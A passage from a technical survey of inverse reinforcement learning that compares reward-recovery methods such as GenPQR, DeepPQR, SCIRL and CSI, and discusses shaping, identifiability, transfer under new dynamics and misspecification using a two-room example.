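| GenPQR | Plain classifier | Neural network | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| GenPQR | AIRL | Neural network | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| DeepPQR | AIRL | Neural network | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GenPQR | Plain classifier | Boosted trees | 1.07 | 0.49 |
| Log-probability as reward | AIRL | None | 3.40 | 0.37 |

With the same policy estimate, GenPQR has a modest advantage over DeepPQR. The advantage grows when a plain classifier replaces AIRL, which also cuts the running time to about an eighth of DeepPQR's. With boosted trees, GenPQR did worse than DeepPQR, possibly because the tree version ran for only four rounds, which leaves a factor of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$ in the bound. The neural version ran for eight rounds, which leaves a factor of 0.43. The bound therefore does not show that either version had converged, although any error that is the same for all states and actions cancels in the final subtraction.

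DeepPQR's dependence on the anchor becomes a serious problem when there are many actions. The experimenters kept the data at 2,500 trajectories and raised the number of actions from 5 to 40. If all 40 actions were equally common, the anchor would appear in only about 625 of the 25,000 steps. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error was above 4 and GenPQR's was below 0.5.

The last test combined two sources of data, one with states, actions and next states but no rewards, and one with states and noisy rewards but no actions. A company might have the second kind if it knows its average revenue in each situation but not which decisions produced it. Neither source is enough to estimate the reward of each action by ordinary regression. GenPQR can use the expert's own policy as the reference and estimate $g$ from the second source.

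With 20 actions and 5,000 additional trajectories of reward data, this version had an error of 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with an anchor action and 2.253 for DeepPQR. Using only 100 additional trajectories was too few to help, as the error was 0.452, about the same as with the anchor. When the experimenters supplied the true probabilities and the true $g$, the error fell from 0.210 to 0.097, so more than half of it came from estimating them.

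The comparison with DeepPQR is slightly uneven because DeepPQR can't use the second source. But GenPQR with an anchor used the same information as DeepPQR and still had a fifth of its error. These tests don't show what happens when the expert departs from the softmax model, and they don't include SCIRL or CSI.

The first version of the work tested the method in small gridworlds against a maximum-entropy method with a linear reward. Its results are hard to use because the numbers in the text and the table do not match. For a nonlinear reward, the table gives correlations of 0.98 for the new method and 0.56 for the older one, while the text gives 0.73 and 0.83.

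### Confidence intervals and survey data

An economist predicting how people would respond to a new policy needs a margin of error as well as an estimate. Flexible classifiers and regressors make that margin hard to calculate because they smooth the data, and the resulting bias can carry over into every later calculation. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) derives a correction that removes most of this bias and yields confidence intervals. The correction estimates how sensitive the final estimate is to errors in the log-probabilities and in the transitions, then adjusts for the errors visible in the data.

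In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias in a policy's estimated value from 0.082 to 0.014. The nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in 97 per cent of the runs. For an agent that adapts to a reduced set of actions, the intervals contained the true value in 94 per cent of runs with 10,000 trajectories but only 90 per cent with 2,500.

The three researchers also studied couples' choice of contraception, as Hotz and Miller had in 1993. They reconstructed the records of 2,104 couples from American surveys of 1970 and 1975. Each year, a couple could use no contraception, use a temporary method or choose sterilization. The researchers estimated that if sterilization were unavailable, the expected discounted number of births would change by −0.006, with an interval from −0.018 to 0.006, at a discount factor of 0.9. In the model, most couples who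 would have chosen sterilization switched to temporary methods.

The calculation uses the log-probability as the reward, so it needs no normalization. Removing sterilization raises the couples' average value by 0.352 under this reward, but that doesn't mean they would be better off, because the figure leaves out the private random bonuses. When the model includes those bonuses, an agent can't gain from losing an option.

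Another application used 731 episodes of illness among employed people, who decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. Here the researchers did normalize the reward, by setting working without a visit to zero. The estimated reward for staying at home without a visit on the first day of illness depended heavily on the assumed discount factor:

| Discount factor | Estimated reward | 95% interval |
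|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.18 | −0.08 to 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.35 to 1.37 |

The intervals cover only sampling error, not uncertainty about the normalization or the discount factor, which the analyst has to assume.

These methods also assume that people know the true transition probabilities, such as how likely a visit to the doctor is to shorten an illness. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the broader problem of inferring people's beliefs along with their preferences. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same literature to study how a recovered reward can carry over to a new setting.

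## When the recovered reward means something

A reward of 4.39 for leaving room 1 and a reward of 1.10 for taking the usual action in either room both explain the 90 per cent expert perfectly. Whether either is right depends on what the user wants to do with it. People make at least five claims about a recovered reward, and they often offer evidence for one as if it supported another.

| Claim | What it requires | Methods that meet it |
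|---|---|---|
| The expert is nearly optimal for the reward | Few classification errors and accurate estimates of what follows each action | SCIRL and CSI, if the data include other actions |
| No other policy is optimal | The expert's action strictly ahead in every state, with exact estimates | SCIRL and CSI in the ideal case |
| The reward ranks all policies correctly in the same environment | The relative cost of every mistake | DeepPQR, GenPQR and plain log-probabilities, for a softmax expert |
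| The reward leads to the right behaviour under new dynamics | A correct assumption about the reward's form, or data from a second environment | DeepPQR and GenPQR with a true normalization, SCIRL in favourable cases |
| The reward is the one the expert had | All of the above, the right discount factor and a known temperature | DeepPQR and GenPQR with a true normalization |

A constant reward satisfies the first claim but not the second. Even a reward for which the expert is uniquely optimal can still be wrong about how well other agents do. Suppose an agent in the two-room example starts in either room with equal probability. Its loss compared with the expert is the discounted sum, over its mistakes, of the gap between the best action-value and that of the action it takes.

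| Cost of a mistake in room 1 | Cost of a mistake in room 2 | Loss from always staying | Loss from always switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

An expert who never makes a mistake fits all three rows, so we can't tell which of the two bad policies is worse. CSI's reward matches the first row only because the user asked for the same margin in both rooms.

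### Potential-based shaping

In general, potential-based shaping turns a reward $R$ into

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + c(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,c(s').$$

The function $c$ is the potential. (Ng, Harada and Russell, who introduced shaping in 1999, wrote it with the opposite sign.) Along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\big[c(s_0) - \gamma c(s_1)\big] + \gamma\big[c(s_1) - \gamma c(s_2)\big] + \dots = c(s_0).$$

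Every policy's value from $s_0$ therefore changes by the same amount, $c(s_0)$, and the differences between policies stay as they were.

The two CSI rewards differ in this way. The potential is the per-state offset between table A and table B, which is −0.5 in room 1 and 1.5 in room 2. For switching out of room 1, the reward from table A is 0.25, and shaping turns it into $0.25 - 0.5 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = -1$, the reward from table B. For staying in room 1, shaping gives $-0.75 - 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = -1$, and both rewards in room 2 become +1.

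*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves the converse, that two rewards on state-action pairs rank all policies the same way only if shaping and positive scaling turn one into the other. Anyone who only needs to rank policies can therefore ignore the potential.

This is useful with a softmax expert, because every reward that explains such an expert is a shaped version of the log-probabilities. The revised GenPQR paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), turns this into a theorem about comparing policies. If the transitions and the discount factor stay fixed, the difference in value between two policies is the same under every reward that explains the behaviour as it is under the true reward. For the 90 per cent expert, with log-probabilities as the reward and room 1 as the start, the policy that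 always makes the usual choice has a value of −0.21 and the policy that always stays has a value of −4.61. With the reward that gives 0 for "stay", the values are 4.39 and 0. The difference is 4.39 in both cases. A user who wants to know which of several policies is best, and by how much, can stop after training the classifier.

But the answer depends on rare events. If the expert stays in room 1 only 5 per cent of the time instead of 10, the value of always staying drops from −4.61 to −5.99. The classifier must therefore estimate small probabilities accurately if we want to evaluate policies that act very differently from the expert.

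### Swapped effects

Now let "switch" keep the agent in its room and "stay" move it to the other. With the room reward (−1, +1), an agent in room 1 gets −2 in total by remaining there and 0 by moving to room 2, so it moves.

An agent with the reward from table A still gets 0.25 for each match with the expert's old labels. In room 1, using "switch" forever is worth 0.5, while "stay" is worth $-0.75 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.5$. The agent chooses "switch", which now keeps it in room 1, and it leaves room 2 if it starts there. If the expert's own reward was (−1, +1), the agent collects 2 less than the maximum from either starting room, which is the worst possible result.

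But the expert may have been following instructions to press "switch" in room 1 and "stay" in room 2, without caring about the rooms. Then the reward from table A is the right one, and the agent that moves to room 2 is making the mistake. The original demonstrations are the same in both cases.

Shaping is no longer harmless here because the expected value it subtracts comes from the old transition probabilities, so the terms don't cancel under new ones. Defining the reward on the next state as well doesn't help in the two rooms, even though, as Cao and colleagues note, shaping of the form $c(s) - \gamma c(s')$ cancels under any dynamics. All four transitions in the swapped building had probability zero in the original, and a transition that never occurs can have any reward without affecting behaviour.

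Even under the milder changes that Piot and colleagues tested, the gain from estimating a reward depended on the form of the true reward.

### A reward on rooms for the 90 per cent expert

Suppose we assume that the expert cares only about which room it is in. The reward then cancels when we compare two actions in the same room, so their difference in action-value comes entirely from where they lead. With $V$ as the soft value, the frequencies require

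$$\log 9 = 0.5\,\big(V(2) - V(1)\big)$$

in room 1, where switching is the usual action, and the same equation in room 2, where staying is. Both give $V(2) - V(1) = 4.39$. The rewards of the two rooms must differ by the same 4.39, because each action's discounted future is the same wherever the agent starts, as long as it leads to the same room. We can add a constant to both rewards, but nothing else is free. Choosing the constant so that they sum to zero gives −2.20 for room 1 and +2.20 for room 2.

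Neither normalized reward from the GenPQR example equals this one. In the original building that makes no difference. After the swap, the expert's behaviour would depend on which reward it really had:

| Reward | Switch in 1 | Stay in 1 | Stay in 2 | Switch in 2 | Chance of choosing room 2 after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.11 | −2.30 | 10% |
| Each room sums to 0 | 1.10 | −1.10 | 1.10 | −1.10 | 10% |
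| "Stay" earns 0 | 4.39 | 0 | 0 | −4.39 | 0.14% |
| Depends on the room alone | −2.20 | −2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 90% |

The chance in the last column is the same in both rooms. The reward with "stay" as the anchor gives the most extreme result, because "switch" no longer takes the agent out of room 1, so the agent can collect 4.39 at every step. Whether a reward transfers depends on the form assumed for it. We cannot predict transfer from the fit, because all four rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly.

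The data can refute some of these assumptions but not others. They can't refute a normalization, because exactly one reward satisfies it whatever the expert does. They can refute the assumption that the reward depends only on the state, because sometimes no such reward fits the expert's behaviour. Suppose the expert stays in room 2 only 80 per cent of the time. The second equation then has $\log 4$ on the left instead of $\log 9$, and no pair of values satisfies both equations. Cao and colleagues derive the general version of this test, with one equation for each state and each action other than a reference action, and one unknown value per state. If no exact solution exists, they suggest a least-squares solution, which in some sense keeps the reward's dependence on actions as small as possible. If the expert stays 90 per cent of the time in one room and 80 per cent in the other, the difference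 between the two values in that solution would be 3.58.

A solution also has to be unique before anyone can conclude much from it. Cao and colleagues give a simple criterion for deterministic transitions. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them from the same state by choosing different actions, or if a chain of such links connects them. A reward on states is unique up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The two rooms are linked because an agent in room 1 can choose either room.

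Suppose a guard alternates between day and night shifts and chooses only which building to watch. We can add 1 to the reward of every day shift and subtract 2 from that of every night shift without changing the guard's choices, because those choices don't affect which shift comes next. Observing these choices therefore can't reveal whether the guard prefers day shifts.

### A second environment

The other way to determine the reward is to observe the same expert in another environment. Cao and colleagues count how many numbers a single environment leaves undetermined. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one potential for each state.

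They prove that two environments, or two discount factors, are enough to determine a softmax expert's reward up to a constant, provided the environments differ sufficiently. They differ sufficiently if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves the expert's behavior the same in both. The original and swapped buildings meet this condition. The reward depends on the room if the expert still heads for room 2 nine times out of ten in the swapped building, and on the labels if it does so one time in ten.

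The comparison also tests whether the experts share a reward, because there may be no single reward that explains two arbitrary policies. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops the same idea of experts who share a reward but face different dynamics and discount factors.

If two environments differ only slightly, the equations still have a unique solution, but small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues regard well-conditioned equations, which don't magnify errors this way, as a key practical requirement. It may also be hard to find the same expert working under two sets of dynamics, or two experts whose rewards are known to be the same.

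### Experts who do not fit the model

So far the expert has behaved as the method assumes. Skalse and Abate asked what happens when the data is unlimited but the model of the expert is wrong. They used two standards for the inferred reward. The weaker one requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank all policies the same way.

They studied three models of the expert. An optimal expert takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational expert samples actions from a softmax of the optimal action-values, which assume optimal choices at every later step. A maximum-entropy expert, which GenPQR assumes, samples actions from a softmax of soft action-values, which account for the randomness of its later choices.

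| Model used for inference | When the inferred reward has the right optimal policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The expert takes all the optimal actions in each state and no others | Never guaranteed |
| Boltzmann-rational | The expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | The model is right, except perhaps for the temperature |
| Maximum-entropy | The model is right, or wrong in ways that have no simple description | The model is right, except perhaps for the temperature |

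The first row applies to SCIRL and CSI. Suppose the expert prefers room 2 but always stays in room 1 out of habit. With exact feature expectations, the example from room 1 requires room 1 to be better, and the example from room 2 requires room 2 to be better, so SCIRL returns the zero reward. CSI returns a reward of 0.25 for staying in either room, which makes the habit part of the recovered goal.

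The Boltzmann model is much more forgiving, because its users don't need to know how often the expert errs or which errors are more common, as long as the best action is also the most frequent one. GenPQR lacks this tolerance. In a small example, a visitor at a junction turns left 60 per cent of the time. Left leads to a hall with ten equally good doors and right to a passage with one door, and all the doors lead outside, where nothing further happens. If the visitor is Boltzmann-rational, left is better by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. But a maximum-entropy visitor values being unpredictable, and with a discount factor of 0.9 the choice among ten doors is worth $0.9 \times \log 10$, or 2.07. An analyst who assumes this kind of visitor will conclude from the same data that, apart from this bonus, right is better by 1.67.

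Skalse and Abate also show that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. For example, shaping the room reward (−1, +1) with a potential of 0 in room 1 and −10 in room 2, using a discount factor of 0.5, gives a reward of 4 for switching out of room 1, −1 for staying there, −4 for staying in room 2 and −9 for leaving it. The expert's policy is still optimal at a discount factor of 0.5. At 0.9, the best policy is to stay in room 1 and leave room 2, although room 2 is still better under the unshaped reward.

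These are all-or-nothing results, and a reward that ranks one obscure pair of policies wrongly might still be good enough. Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking, but left the question for later work. But in a follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how far apart two rewards are and concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

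People depart from the standard models. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to evidence that people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are less impatient about delays further in the future, and that they are often sensitive to risk. Researchers have built both traits into models of the expert. A 2021 study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that wrong models can cause large errors in the recovered reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. It is harder to learn the model of the expert from the same data as the reward. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that there are always degenerate solutions if the learner prefers the simplest combination of model and reward.

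### An explanation or the expert's own reward

How much this matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate accept that a reward used for imitation need not match the demonstrator's intentions, as long as it helps the agent imitate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* is similarly modest about misspecification. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability has a maximum-entropy explanation, and the normalized reward remains well defined even if the expert chose actions in some other way, though it may not be the reward that motivated the expert.

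Cao and colleagues want to recover the specific reward people face, because predicting what people will do in changed circumstances requires it. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour will mispredict the new. The log-probability reward is a poor candidate by this standard, because it gives every state a soft value of zero, as if the expert never needed to think about where an action leads. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted expert.

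The first position is sound for comparing policies in a fixed environment, where the theorem shows that any explanation will do. It is harder to defend for imitation. If the environment stays the same, a good classifier is enough, so the main reason to estimate a reward is that the environment may change. The imitator then needs the same assumptions about the reward's form as the economist. But the imitator needs only the best behaviour in the new environment, so the scale of the reward doesn't matter, whereas an economist predicting how often people will make mistakes needs the reward in units of their noise.

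### Accepting a set of rewards

Some researchers keep the whole feasible set instead of adding assumptions until one reward remains. A reward is either in that set or not. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) instead measure how well a reward fits by the difference between the best achievable value under that reward and the expert's value under it. For the two-room expert starting in room 1, the difference is 0.01 under the reward (1, 0.99) and 2 under the reward (1, −1), whereas the feasible set excludes both without distinguishing them.

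The softer measure also needs less data in large problems. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the feasible set efficiently when there are very many states, even if rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In that setting, their algorithm tests whether a given reward fits, and the amount of data it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. But it tests the first claim in the list, that the expert is nearly optimal, so a constant reward gets a perfect score.

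*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators. The user gives an upper limit on how much each one loses compared with the optimum, and the method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Adding demonstrators can only shrink this set of rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that an unseen optimal expert can be nearly optimal under the remaining rewards, even if no demonstrator is, provided the demonstrators' failings are varied enough to rule out the wrong rewards. The constant reward again survives, because every policy is optimal under it, so they add further criteria to avoid it.

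A lower limit on the loss would exclude it. Lazzati and colleagues allow one for a single expert, whose loss may lie in a known range. In the two-room example, an agent that starts in room 1 and always switches spends two thirds of its discounted time in room 1, while the best policy for someone who prefers room 2 spends half. If we know that the agent loses at most 0.1 per step on average, room 2 can be better than room 1 by at most 0.6 or worse by at most 0.3. If we also know that it loses at least 0.05, the difference must be between 0.3 and 0.6 in favour of room 2, or between 0.15 and 0.3 in favour of room 1. If we also observe the usual two-room expert, with a loss of at most 0.05, room 1 can be better by at most 0.1, which rules out the second range. Room 2 must therefore be better by between 0.3 and 0.6. Together, these limits on the loss give both the direction and the approximate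 size of the preference, which the perfect expert's demonstration alone could not.
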